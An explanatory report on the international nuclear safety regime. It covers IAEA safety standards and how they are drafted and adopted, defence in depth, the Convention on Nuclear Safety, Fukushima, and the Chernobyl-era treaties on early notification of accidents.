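# The international nuclear safety regime: IAEA standards, conventions and peer review

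## Who is responsible for nuclear safety

Nuclear safety means preventing accidents at nuclear facilities and limiting the harm from radiation when one happens. This is mainly the job of the company or agency that runs a plant (the operator) and the national authority that licenses and inspects it (the regulatory body). Governments and the nuclear industry have also created international safety standards, treaties and review visits by foreign experts. They do much of this work through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna. States set it up in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology, and it also writes safety standards and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. No international body licenses power reactors or has the power to close an unsafe one.

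### How a reactor accident happens

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium and plutonium atoms. The fragments, or fission products, are highly radioactive. They cause the harm if they escape, and the heat they give off as they decay makes escape more likely. Operators can stop the splitting very quickly by inserting control rods, an emergency shutdown called a scram, but they cannot stop the decay. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992), a chapter of a training handbook, puts this heat at roughly 7% of the reactor's earlier power at shutdown, about 2% after an hour and 1% after a day. A reactor running at 1,000 megawatts would still produce about 70 megawatts just after shutdown and about 10 megawatts the next day.

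The tail of that curve matters as much as its start. For rough estimates the handbook offers a formula with a single half-life:

$$\dot{Q} = \dot{Q}_0 \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

Here $\dot{Q}_0$ is the decay heat at shutdown, $t$ is the time since then and $h$ is the half-life. With the one-hour half-life used in the handbook's worked example, the 70 megawatts would fall to about 0.02 megawatts in twelve hours, far below what the percentages above imply. Real decay heat falls more slowly because a core holds hundreds of radioactive substances. The short-lived ones decay first, and the rest keep the fuel hot for weeks or months. Somebody has to keep cooling the fuel throughout that time to stop it from melting.

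Engineers name three safety functions: controlling the chain reaction, cooling the fuel and confining the radioactive material. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators lost control of the reaction. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, in March 2011, the reaction stopped as it should, but the cooling failed. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) reconstructs the sequence. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant's outside power supply. About 50 minutes later, the largest of several tsunami waves, which ran up to a height of 14–15 metres, came over seawalls designed for 5.5 metres. It wrecked the seawater pumps and most of the emergency diesel generators or their connections, and it flooded the battery supply in Units 1, 2 and 4. Staff in the control room for Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the water level in the reactors. Fuel melted in Units 1, 2 and 3, and the containment vessels of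 all three failed. Hydrogen exploded in three reactor buildings. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

### Defence in depth

The standard protection against such a sequence is defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that one failure does not lead to a release. These layers include four physical barriers between the fission products and the outside. The Uzbek government's guide *NPP Safety* (2026) lists them: the ceramic fuel pellet (which holds most of the fission products), the sealed zirconium-alloy tube around the pellets, the steel reactor vessel and the concrete containment building.

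Barriers are not enough, since an overheating core can destroy them one after another. Equipment and people have to protect the barriers, and the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), the work of an expert advisory group, sorts that protection into five levels:

1. Cautious design and good construction, to keep the plant in normal operation.
2. Control and protection systems, to detect a departure from normal and correct it.
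3. Safety systems such as emergency cooling, to handle the accidents that the designers planned for (the "design basis").
4. Accident management, in which staff use whatever still works to halt a severe accident and keep the containment intact.
5. Emergency response outside the plant, to protect the public from a release.

Defence in depth depends on its levels being independent. If three levels each fail once in a hundred demands and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in a million. If a single flood can disable all three, the risk of losing them together depends mainly on how often such a flood occurs. In 1996 the advisory group identified fire, flooding and earthquakes as hazards that could both start an accident and disable the means of coping with it. Fifteen years later, flooding at Fukushima defeated the first three levels at once and left the staff without the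 instruments and power they needed for the fourth. The IAEA concluded that the concept was still valid but that plants needed to apply it better. In the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), the advisory group kept all five levels for small modular reactors but warned that these might be more prone to shared failures from external hazards.

For future plants, the 1996 group assumed a chance of severe core damage below one in 100,000 per plant per year, with a major radioactive release at least ten times rarer. When the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *Nuclear Safety* in 2010, 437 power reactors were operating. If every one of them had just met that target, the world could have expected severe core damage about once in 230 years. The Fukushima accident damaged three cores in a few days. The plant was much older than the target,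 so the accident doesn't refute the figure, but it shows how wrong a calculation that treats failures as separate can be when they share a cause.

### Safety, security and safeguards

People outside the field often confuse safety, security and safeguards. Safety concerns accidents, while security concerns deliberate harm, such as theft and sabotage. Under safeguards, inspectors verify that a government is not taking nuclear material from its civilian programme to make weapons.

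Safety and security share a good deal of hardware, such as thick concrete, which contains radiation and keeps out attackers. They can also conflict, as when a locked door that would stop an intruder slows down a fire crew. The IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) therefore call for designers to plan the two together.

Only safeguards legally require international inspection. Under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every party without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA counts 186 such states among the treaty's 191 parties. Its inspectors routinely visit the points in a plant through which nuclear material should flow. According to the IAEA's overview of safeguards, they may also carry out special inspections when a state's information is inadequate. An IAEA safety team can visit the same plant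 only if the government invites it.

States accepted international inspectors for safeguards but not for safety. According to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, without verification states would have gone on suspecting one another's nuclear programmes, and many would have kept a weapons option open "just in case". Each government's restraint depended on being able to check the others, since a government that cheated would hide it. By contrast, no government wants its reactor to melt down, and an accident hurts its own population first, so it was easier to trust governments to keep reactors safe out of self-interest. That trust is only partly justified, because a government can gain from postponing an expensive upgrade, and people across the border carry part of the risk without getting any of the electricity.

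### The operator, the regulator and the state

The basic rule is that the operator has prime responsibility for safety. Under the IAEA's principles, the licence holder keeps this responsibility for the whole life of the plant and cannot delegate it to anyone else, including a designer or contractor. An operator running a plant without a licence is still responsible. Responsibility rests with the operator because its staff control the plant every day and know its condition, whereas an inspector sees only a sample. If official approval shifted the responsibility to the regulator, an operator could start to treat passing an inspection as the same thing as being safe.

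The state's job is to make the operator live up to this. In the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, the main treaty in the field, governments undertake to maintain a licensing system, inspect plants, and enforce the terms of licences, revoking them if necessary. They must give the regulatory body adequate authority, staff and money, and effectively separate its functions from those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. In the preamble, the parties also reaffirm that responsibility for safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant. Governments repeated the point for waste in the *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management*, using the phrase "ultimate responsibility". In the foreword to the IAEA's 1996 report, the Director General stated the agency's position that states "can be advised, but they cannot be relieved of this responsibility."

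Fallout crosses borders, as the parties to the 1994 treaty acknowledge in the same preamble. But governments have had several reasons for not wanting an international regulator with the power to inspect any plant and shut it down. Closing a reactor takes electricity off the grid, and few states would leave that decision to foreigners. People who live near a plant want the officials in charge of it to answer to them. Licensing also depends on each country's law and courts, which an outside regulator would have to work through or override.

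The Convention's terms were also shaped by bargaining. After Chernobyl, negotiators wanted the countries with the most worrying reactors, in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, to join. Officials told the GAO that this was why the Convention was "incentive-oriented" and designed to attract as many signatures as possible. Those countries would probably have stayed out of a treaty with the power to close plants, so the terms could go no further than reluctant governments would accept.

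Fukushima is the best argument against relying on national responsibility alone. Japan had an experienced operator and a long-established system of regulation. Yet the IAEA found that people in Japan widely assumed an accident on this scale was unthinkable. The operators accepted this assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. The operator's own trial calculations had given flood levels similar to those of March 2011, but it was still evaluating them and had not added protection when the tsunami struck. National responsibility works poorly when everyone in the national system makes the same mistake. That is a good reason to involve outsiders, but it does not settle whether they need the power to compel changes or only access and a chance to be heard.

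### What states and operators set up instead

Separate arrangements take the place of a world regulator. They include the treaties, the standards and two kinds of IAEA mission. The Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) reviews how a plant is run, and the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) reviews a national regulator. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is an industry body whose members review one another's plants. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates events by severity. Safeguards appear in the last row for comparison.

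| Arrangement | Year | Whom it binds | Who reviews | What the public sees | What follows from failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA safety standards | 2006 (current principles) | The IAEA, and states in work it assists; otherwise by choice | National regulators; IAEA missions use them as a yardstick | The full text | Nothing internationally; national penalties where a state has made them law |
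| OSART and IRRS missions | From 1983 (plants) and 1992 (regulators) | No one; the state invites the team | Experts from other countries | The report, if the host agrees | Recommendations |
| Conventions on early notification and on assistance | 1986 | Parties | No regular review | No regular reports | No penalty |
| WANO peer reviews | 1989 | Member operators | Staff of other operators | Very little | Pressure from other members |
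| INES | 1990 | No one | The country concerned rates its own event | A rating from 0 to 7 | Nothing |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 1994 | Parties | Other parties, behind closed doors | A summary of each meeting; national reports if states post them | Consultation |
| Joint Convention on spent fuel and waste | 1997 | Parties | Other parties | A summary of each meeting | Consultation; no penalty |
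| Euratom safety directive | 2009 | EU member states | The European Commission | The Commission's progress reports | The Commission can take the state to the EU's court |
| Safeguards agreements | 1970 (treaty in force) | Non-Proliferation Treaty parties without nuclear weapons | IAEA inspectors | Yearly overall conclusions | Report to the IAEA's Board, which can go to the UN Security Council |

The third column is a poor measure of strength, because a binding treaty can leave much to each state's discretion. The Convention on Nuclear Safety is binding international law, but all ten of its articles on safety practice, Articles 10 to 19, open with a promise that each party "shall take the appropriate steps to ensure" something, and the party largely decides what is appropriate. Radiation doses must stay within limits that each state sets. Designs must provide "several reliable levels" of protection,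 with no number given. Article 6 is firmer at first on old plants, requiring governments to make all reasonably practicable improvements urgently. But if a plant cannot reach the necessary level, plans to shut it down only "should" follow, on a timetable that may take account of "the whole energy context". A government short of electricity could keep a substandard reactor running for years and argue that it was in compliance. Another party that disagreed could raise the matter at a meeting, where Article 29 provides only for consultation.

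A party clearly cannot avoid the review procedure. Before every review meeting, it must report on what it has done, and the other parties may question it.

The IAEA's standards are more detailed than the Convention but have less legal force. In its 2025 draft standard on running nuclear power plants, the IAEA writes that the operating organisation "shall have the prime responsibility for safety", and sets out requirements for radiation protection, severe accidents and preparation for decommissioning. Despite the word "shall", a state may ignore the standard unless the IAEA is assisting the work in question. But if a national regulator copies a requirement into its own rules, an operator that breaks it can lose its licence, which is more serious than anything in the Convention. The standards also supply some of the detail that the Convention leaves out. In the Convention's preamble, the parties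 recognise international safety guidelines as a source of guidance on current practice, and the IAEA offers its standards to governments to help them judge how well they are meeting their treaty obligations.

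## How the IAEA writes safety standards and how countries adopt them

The IAEA published its first safety standard, on handling radioisotopes, in 1958, a year after its founding. The series now covers every peaceful use of radiation, from power reactors to medical scans. In *Overview of the IAEA Safety Standards*, IAEA official Maria Nikolaki (2025) counted 133 published standards, about a fifth of them under revision, and expected the full set to reach 145. The IAEA writes the standards mainly for national regulators.

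### Principles, requirements and guides

The standards come in three tiers. The top tier, the Safety Fundamentals, is a single short book, SF-1. It contains one objective, to protect people and the environment from harmful radiation, and ten principles. It is written in language that a minister without technical training can follow. The second tier, the Safety Requirements, sets out the conditions for meeting that objective. The third tier, the Safety Guides, contains recommendations on how to meet the requirements.

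The verb usually shows which tier a sentence belongs to. The principles in SF-1 use "must", the Requirements use "shall" and the Guides use "should". A plant that fails to satisfy a "shall" statement does not meet the standard, but one that departs from a "should" statement may still meet it if the operator can show that another method works as well. The IAEA (2025) confirmed in its long-term plan for the series that such alternatives are acceptable.

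The rules on floods and other external hazards show how a general principle is applied in engineering. Principle 8 in SF-1 calls for "all practical efforts" to prevent and mitigate accidents, chiefly through defence in depth, but the IAEA's explanation of the principle doesn't mention floods.

Requirement 17 of the IAEA's *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, a standard one tier below the Safety Fundamentals, addresses external hazards. Designers must identify all foreseeable hazards inside and outside the plant, including those that people cause, and evaluate their effects. They then use the results to lay out the plant and to choose the events it must withstand. A separate standard on site evaluation, SSR-1, covers which external hazards to consider at a given place.

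The matching guide is the IAEA's *SSG-68 Design of Nuclear Installations Against External Events Excluding Earthquakes*. The IAEA's draft also had designers consider a hazard worse than the one they had designed for, to find out how much margin the plant has and whether it has a "cliff edge", a point at which a slightly worse hazard does far more damage. The tsunami at Fukushima exceeded such a point.

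None of the three tiers sets a height for a seawall, so a country could copy all of them into its law and still build the wall too low. The right height depends on the coast and has to come from a site study, which the operator normally carries out and the national regulator checks.

### From proposal to publication

The IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020), a manual for its staff, sets out 14 steps for preparing and reviewing a safety standard. Five specialist committees review the work, covering nuclear safety, radiation, waste, transport and emergencies. Their members come from national authorities. The Commission on Safety Standards, which is above the committees, also reviews the work and oversees the whole series.

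| Steps | What happens | Minimum time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4 | Staff propose a new or revised standard; the committees and then the Commission approve the proposal | 7 months |
| 5–7 | Staff and outside experts write a draft; the committees review it | 6–16 months |
| 8–9 | Member states comment; staff revise the draft | 6–8 months |
| 10–11 | Staff and the committees check the revised draft | 4 months |
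| 12 | Editors prepare the text; the Commission endorses it | 4 months |
| 13 | The Board of Governors approves it (Fundamentals and Requirements only) | 3.5 months |
| 14 | The IAEA publishes it | 1 month |

For Guides, the Director General's approval takes the place of the Board's.

Member states normally get 120 days to comment on a draft standard. The IAEA expects each government to consult within its country, send one combined set of comments and raise any objections during this period rather than later. IAEA staff must list every comment and how they dealt with it. If a government and an observer organisation disagree, the government's comment takes precedence.

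An in-house reviewer also checks the text for consistency and clarity. The reviewer's duties include rewriting or deleting statements "likely to have adverse political, financial or other consequences for the IAEA". The committees are supposed to see any substantial changes, which limits what the secretariat can remove without their knowledge.

The minimum times add up to about two and a half years for a short addendum and about three and a half for a standard that takes a year to draft. In practice it can take much longer. Drafting meetings for SF-1 began in 2000, and the Board approved the text in September 2006. After Fukushima, the IAEA revised five sets of Requirements together. This work stemmed from an action plan of September 2011, according to the preface to the IAEA's *Safety Assessment for Facilities and Activities* (2014). The IAEA published the revised design requirements in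 2016, five years after the accident.

### Routes into national law

The standards have legal force in a country only if it adopts them, except in projects that the IAEA assists or has an agreement for. Many governments write them into their own regulations, as Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, noted in the foreword to SF-1. In the 2025 plan, the Commission argued for keeping the upper tiers of the standards stable because states may have built parts of them into national rules.

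The Netherlands applies IAEA standards through the licence for its one nuclear power plant, at Borssele. Dutch authorities amend IAEA Requirements and Guides for local use and refer to the resulting rules in the licence. An IAEA recommendation worded as "should" can then become a condition that the operator has to satisfy. The *Dutch Safety Requirements for Nuclear Reactors*, a separate national text, cover reactors from site evaluation to dismantling and include an annex on protection against hazards.

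Germany already had decades of its own rules, so it wrote its own safety requirements and used the IAEA's as a benchmark. GRS, the country's technical safety organisation, lists comparisons of the German text of March 2015 with the IAEA's SSR-2/1, with older German criteria and guidelines, and with the 2008 reference levels of the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA). Such comparisons can reveal gaps in the rules, but not safety problems at a plant.

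Jordan has no nuclear power plant, and in 2010 the GAO described it as still building the regulatory system it would need for one. In November 2026 an IAEA mission found a "well-established regulatory framework" there and suggested improvements in line with the IAEA standards, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reviews Jordan's nuclear regulatory framework* (2026). A government that invites a review, such as an OSART or IRRS mission, therefore comes under some pressure to follow standards it is not required to adopt.

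Adopting the text of the standards takes less time than developing the expertise to apply them. The IAEA's *Establishing the Safety Infrastructure for a Nuclear Power Programme* allows 10–15 years, under the best conditions, between first considering nuclear power and starting up a plant. In that time, a country has to train people who can understand and challenge a vendor's safety analysis.

Suppliers can shape a newcomer's rules too. In September 2026 the US Trade and Development Agency agreed to fund technical help for TÜNAŞ, Turkey's state nuclear development company, according to nuclear-news' *US-Turkey agreement to accelerate SMR deployment* (2026). A year-long study costing about $2 million will examine American reactor designs and recommend regulatory changes to Turkey's energy ministry and regulator. The US agency said this would give American companies early access to the market.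 Turkey gets expertise, but from a government that wants to sell it reactors, and the advice may reflect American practice more than the IAEA's. China's Global Network for SMR Innovation also covers standards, along with technology and deployment, according to World Nuclear News' *China launches Global Network for SMR Innovation* (2026).

Data on how widely countries have adopted IAEA standards are scarce. In its 2010 survey, the GAO received replies from 32 of the 64 parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but it asked about the value of the treaty, not about which standards each country had adopted. Zhou, Luo and Lee (2026), in *Challenges and Strategies for the Standardization of WANO Best Practices in Japan*, used official documents to compare Japan, China and South Korea. They argued that the effect of IAEA standards depends heavily on a country's institutional capacity, the independence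 of its regulator and its political commitment. However, they studied the practices that WANO promotes and did not measure adoption of the IAEA standards.

A joint review of Nuward, a French small reactor design, is the closest thing to a measurement of how far national approaches agree. Several European regulators took part and noted where their approaches differed. In the second phase, they traced most of the differences to guidance and to how each country applied its requirements, and few to the requirements themselves, according to World Nuclear News' *Second phase of Nuward review completed*. These countries therefore seem to agree on roughly what belongs in the IAEA's second tier, its safety requirements, and to differ on the third, its safety guides. The IAEA may be only partly responsible for this agreement, since European regulators also negotiate reference levels among themselves.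 The review also provides little evidence about countries elsewhere that are new to nuclear power.

### Does consensus set the bar too low?

A standard that needs wide agreement may be set at a level that experienced regulators already meet. SF-1 was written to set out principles that every IAEA member state could accept. It calls for the highest level of safety "that can reasonably be achieved" without "unduly limiting" the use of a plant, but it gives no number, so a regulator that is satisfied with its own plants can easily conclude that they pass.

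Countries with nuclear experience also did much of the writing. SF-1 lists the people involved. Of the 22 countries with members on the Commission in 2006, 18 already had nuclear power plants. Six of the 18 contributors from outside the IAEA were British. People from countries with nuclear plants know what works, but they have little reason to write requirements that their own plants would fail.

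Japan is the best evidence against the objection, because international practice was more demanding than its rules even though the country was very experienced. It had one of the world's largest reactor fleets and a member on the 2006 Commission. Yet the IAEA's 2015 report on Fukushima found that Japanese rules had not kept up with international practice in important areas, including re-evaluating natural hazards and managing severe accidents. The problem was that no one outside Japan could force it to update its rules.

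Defenders of consensus standards can also reply that countries with few nuclear specialists need them more than established regulators do. Such a country gets a full set of rules that many regulators have already debated, and it would need years to write anything comparable. This seems right about the text itself, but the benefit depends on whether the country can apply the rules and whether they cover the kind of reactor it wants to build, and coverage is now a problem.

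### Small modular reactors and the push for common rules

Small modular reactors (SMRs) produce much less power than conventional ones, and their makers hope to build them in factories and sell them in many countries. Some designs use gas, liquid metal or molten salt as a coolant instead of water, and the current SSR-2/1 does not cover these designs. The Dutch requirements are similarly limited to stationary reactors cooled by ordinary water.

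The IAEA is working on a revision that would cover the new designs. According to GRS's *DS562*, a page that tracks the draft, the planned scope includes gas-cooled and molten-salt reactors, transportable plants and ship propulsion, but not aviation or space. The revision also aims to give more practical help to countries starting a nuclear programme. In 2026 it was at Step 4, the Commission's review of the proposal. Given the minimum times in the manual, the finished text is unlikely before 2029.

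A guide on demonstrating the safety of innovative reactor technology is further along. IAEA staff argued for it in the *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2022), citing growing interest in SMRs. GRS's *Safety Standards in development* (2025) lists it as having reached the member-state comment stage nearly three years later. By then the IAEA was also revising the site evaluation requirements and the guide on weather and flood hazards. The Commission wants to start reviewing SF-1 as well, so most of the standards from Principle 8 down to the advice on floods could change within a few years.

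In the 2025 plan, the Commission kept the three tiers but asked for a faster process, with the time spent on each standard proportionate to its novelty, complexity and importance for safety. It also wants enough to be known about a new subject before work on a Guide begins. Until then, the IAEA would publish less formal Safety Reports. This is sensible, since a premature Guide could spread bad advice, but the first countries to license a new type of reactor may have to do so without a Guide, and some of them could be new to nuclear power.

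The IAEA launched a separate programme, the Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative (NHSI), in 2022. The plan was to share information and reduce duplicate reviews of the same design while each country kept its own licensing decision, according to NucNet's *IAEA leads drive for increased regulatory harmonisation* (2022). Between 2022 and 2024, a working group led by the SMR Regulators' Forum developed a six-step process for one regulator to use another's completed assessment. The second phase, in 2025 and 2026, included the IAEA's *Regulatory Cooperation Toolkit*, a set of templates, tables and questionnaires for applying that process. On the industry side, participants are comparing engineering codes and looking at how countries approve large components that take years to make.

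The Nuward result suggests that this is a better use of effort than rewriting the top-level requirements, where the reviewers found few differences. European regulators are going further. At their spring 2026 meeting in Stockholm, the members of WENRA approved the name and governance of EN-GARDE, a scheme for assessing reactor designs on a generic European basis (WENRA, 2026). At an IAEA ministerial conference in South Korea in October 2026, the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, called for internationally aligned regulation.

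Relying on another country's review makes it more likely that a mistake will go unnoticed, however. When ten regulators examine a design separately, one may notice what the others missed, but if nine of them rely on the first, its mistake can end up in all ten countries. A regulator can reduce this risk by rechecking the parts of the review that matter most at its own sites, such as flooding, but that takes specialists, and countries new to nuclear power have the fewest.

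## Chernobyl and the duty to notify other countries

A country downwind of a nuclear accident needs to know what has escaped and how much, and at first only the country with the damaged reactor can provide that information. When the Chernobyl accident happened in April 1986, no worldwide treaty required governments to share it. The Soviet Union did not disclose the accident for almost three days, and its neighbours found out from their own instruments.

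### How the news got out

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. The radioactive cloud reached Sweden on Sunday. Sweden had a network of 25 permanent gamma-ray stations dating from the nuclear weapons tests of around 1960. According to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), some of these stations began to register a rise that Sunday, but the institute did not start collecting their readings systematically until Monday morning.

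Early on Monday 28 April, a station at Mikołajki in north-eastern Poland measured a 700-fold increase in airborne radioactivity. The news reached the central laboratory in Warsaw at about 9 a.m., its department head Zbigniew Jaworowski recalled in *The first four weeks*. In Sweden, employees who had crossed open ground set off alarms at the exit gates of the Forsmark nuclear plant. The managers found nothing wrong inside the reactor buildings but declared an alert and sent about 600 people away.

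The Swedish institute heard of the alarm at Forsmark at around 10 a.m. Soon a research centre 200 km down the coast also reported abnormal radiation levels, which made a leak at Forsmark less likely. At 12:15 the news reached staff at the National Defence Research Institute, who ran a network of air samplers for detecting nuclear tests. They analysed their latest Stockholm filter and found a mix of radioactive substances that could only have come from a reactor. They then used weather data to trace the air back over Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. By about 1 p.m. they had ruled out every Swedish reactor and listed five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

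According to Time magazine, Soviet officials maintained for six hours that nothing had happened. At 9 p.m., almost 68 hours after the explosion, a Moscow newsreader read a four-sentence statement saying that there had been an accident, one reactor was damaged, the victims were getting help, and the government had set up a commission.

The announcement gave neighbouring countries no information they could use to protect people. US embassy cables from Tuesday, in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Accident* (1986), say that Western diplomats in Moscow could not find anyone who would discuss the accident. The Swedish ambassador had submitted a long list of technical questions and received no answers. The health ministry told the Americans that radiation was not above average "in Moscow". The BBC reported that the Soviet embassy in Stockholm had asked Swedish experts how to put out a fire at a nuclear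 plant. A second Soviet statement that evening identified the damaged unit, admitted two deaths and said that people had been evacuated, but gave no radiation levels.

### What the delay cost

The best evidence that the lack of reliable Soviet information caused harm comes from Poland. A reactor accident releases radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland and can cause cancer, especially in children. A dose of ordinary iodine fills the gland and blocks the radioactive kind, but it works best before or soon after exposure. Poland had plenty of potassium iodide but little time. Without reliable information from the Soviet Union, a government commission had to plan for the worst case. Distribution began on the evening of 29 April and reached about 10.5 million children.

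In *Iodide Prophylaxis in Poland After the Chernobyl Reactor Accident*, Nauman and Wolff estimated how much a single dose of iodine reduced the radiation dose to a young child's thyroid, depending on when the child took it. They also extrapolated to estimate the reduction if the warning had come earlier.

| Day of treatment | Reduction in thyroid dose |
| --- | --- |
| 27 April (with 48 hours' more warning) | 67% |
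| 28 April (with 24 hours' more warning) | 53% |
| 29 April | 40% |
| 30 April | 25% |
| 1 May | 12% |
| 2 May | 8% |

On these figures, a child treated on 29 April still received 60% of an untreated child's dose. Treatment two days earlier would have reduced this to 33%. The extrapolation comes from a model, and the number of illnesses the delay caused, if any, is much harder to estimate. The follow-up study found no childhood thyroid cancers four years after the accident, but that was too early to be reassuring. Polish authorities also caused some of the delay, since they did not tell the public about the contamination for many hours, according to Polskie Radio.

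The fallout harmed Sweden more than the delay in notification did. Swedish authorities never considered iodine tablets necessary. Farmers had to keep cows indoors, until late June in the worst-affected areas, and reindeer herders faced years of contaminated meat, but earlier notification would have prevented little of this.

### Two treaties in five months

Governments had earlier work to draw on. According to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, the Nordic countries signed an assistance agreement with the IAEA in 1963, and in 1984 and 1985 the agency published voluntary guidelines on mutual help and on exchanging information about releases that cross borders. There had been too little interest in making the guidelines binding.

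On 5 May, the G7's *Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* (1986) criticised the Soviet Union for not providing prompt information and called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. The IAEA's Board decided on 21 May to have experts draft one. Experts from 62 countries, including the Soviet Union, met in Vienna on 21 July and by 15 August had finished two conventions, one on notification and one on assistance. The IAEA's General Conference adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident came into force a month later because it needed only three states to accept it, and the assistance convention followed in February 1987. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) counted 133 parties to the notification convention, including Euratom and three United Nations agencies.

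Under the assistance convention, a state in difficulty can ask the IAEA or any other party for help, and parties tell the agency in advance which experts and equipment they could send. A party that receives a request must answer promptly, but it can refuse. The requesting state normally directs the work on its own territory. The United States made clear during the drafting that it would expect reimbursement, although it might waive it.

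### When a government has to report

Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 2019) covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", including military reactors. It also covers fuel-cycle and waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, and radioisotopes used in medicine, industry, research and spacecraft.

An accident at a facility or in an activity covered by the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident triggers the duty to notify only if it meets two conditions. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to, and the release must have crossed a border, or be able to, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention doesn't define that phrase or set a numerical threshold, and in practice the government of the country that had the accident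 is the first to judge whether the release qualifies.

Several negotiators saw that the threshold for reporting a release was vague. The drafting record, the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), shows that Italy wanted governments to report any significant release, whether or not it crossed a border. Its expert argued that governments should warn other countries until it was clear that those countries were safe, and refused to join the consensus on the article. Austria joined but asked for a definition that would apply worldwide. Sweden's expert suggested that neighbours could agree on precise trigger levels between themselves. The vagueness matters for smaller accidents and for the first hours of a large one, when staff may not know how severe it is. It would have made no difference at Chernobyl, where the release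 was enormous.

Nuclear weapons were the hardest issue. Until the day before the final session, the American expert had instructions to oppose even an implicit mention of them. The compromise was Article 3, under which parties "may notify" others of accidents that Article 1 doesn't cover. China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all said they would voluntarily report weapons accidents whose effects crossed borders. France said it would have preferred a convention covering every kind of accident, but also held that states implicitly kept the right to withhold information for national security. If other states accepted that reading, it would also weaken the duty to report accidents at military reactors.

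### What a government has to report

Once the duty applies, the government must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every state that the accident may physically affect, giving the nature, time and place of the accident. It must then promptly supply whatever it knows about the cause, the amount and composition of the release, the height it reached, the weather, radiation measurements and protective measures, and keep this information up to date. Sweden and Poland lacked these facts in 1986. The government must also respond promptly to questions from affected countries, "as far as is reasonably practicable". The IAEA passes the first notification on to all its members and supplies the details to those that ask.

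Only the country responsible for the accident has a duty to notify others. One American expert praised this arrangement because it avoided confusion over who should report. But if the responsible country says nothing, no other party has to report the accident, even if its detectors have picked up the release. The IAEA can pass on a notification but has no power under the convention to demand one or to inspect the site.

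A government that breaks the notification rules faces no sanction. Other parties can negotiate with it, and after a year they can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one side has opted out of those procedures. A ruling could establish publicly that a state had broken the rules, but it would come too late to help people take protective measures such as iodine tablets.

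### The alert systems today

The IAEA now receives notifications at its Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna, which has staff on call day and night. Each country names an official contact point. In an emergency the contact point files a report on a secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). The centre checks that the report is genuine, asks for missing details and alerts the other contact points. Countries can use the same site to ask for help or to report lesser events. A companion system collects and maps radiation measurements.

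The European Union set up its own system, ECURIE, by a Council decision of December 1987. A member state must notify the European Commission and the countries at risk when it decides to take widespread measures to protect its population in a radiological emergency. That is a clearer trigger than "radiological safety significance", because everyone can see whether a government has told people to stay indoors. The duty can also fall on a country that detects dangerous levels of radioactivity coming from elsewhere, if it takes such measures. But a government that plays down an accident and takes no protective measures would not trigger the duty.

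Alongside ECURIE, national networks send readings from several thousand automatic stations to a shared European platform, usually at least once a day and more often in an emergency. This addresses a weakness seen in 1986, when Swedish instruments detected the cloud on a Sunday but nobody checked the readings that day.

### Fukushima, ruthenium and Nyonoksa

Japan used the official channel during the Fukushima accident. The IAEA's public updates for 11 March 2011, the day of the tsunami, show that Japanese authorities had already told the agency about the emergency at the plant. The first hydrogen explosion, which was shown on television, happened a day later. Outsiders still complained about the quality of the information. Within a week, Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's Director General, had asked for faster and more detailed reports and flown to Tokyo. In April, South Korea objected that Japan had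 not warned it before the plant's operator released thousands of tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea. Stations built to detect nuclear tests tracked the airborne material across the Pacific, which helped other countries check what Japan was telling them.

At the start of October 2017, laboratories across Europe found ruthenium-106 in the air, though no country had reported a release. The other substances that a damaged reactor would release were absent, which pointed to a plant that handles spent fuel or makes radiation sources. The IAEA asked governments for measurements and possible causes. Dozens sent data, but none admitted to an accident. In November the French radiation safety institute, IRSN, calculated that the most likely origin lay between the Volga and the Urals. Russia's weather service then published September readings from Argayash, near the Mayak reprocessing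 complex, that were almost a thousand times the previous month's level. Rosatom, the state nuclear company that runs Mayak, denied any accident there. In 2019 a large group of scientists led by Olivier Masson combined more than 1,300 measurements and concluded that the release had probably come from Mayak.

Even if that is right, Russia could argue that it broke no rule. The concentrations measured elsewhere in Europe were far too low to harm anyone, so the release arguably had no "radiological safety significance" for another state. Yet IRSN said an accident of that size in France would have required measures to protect people within a few kilometres of the site. Italy's 1986 proposal would have covered such a case.

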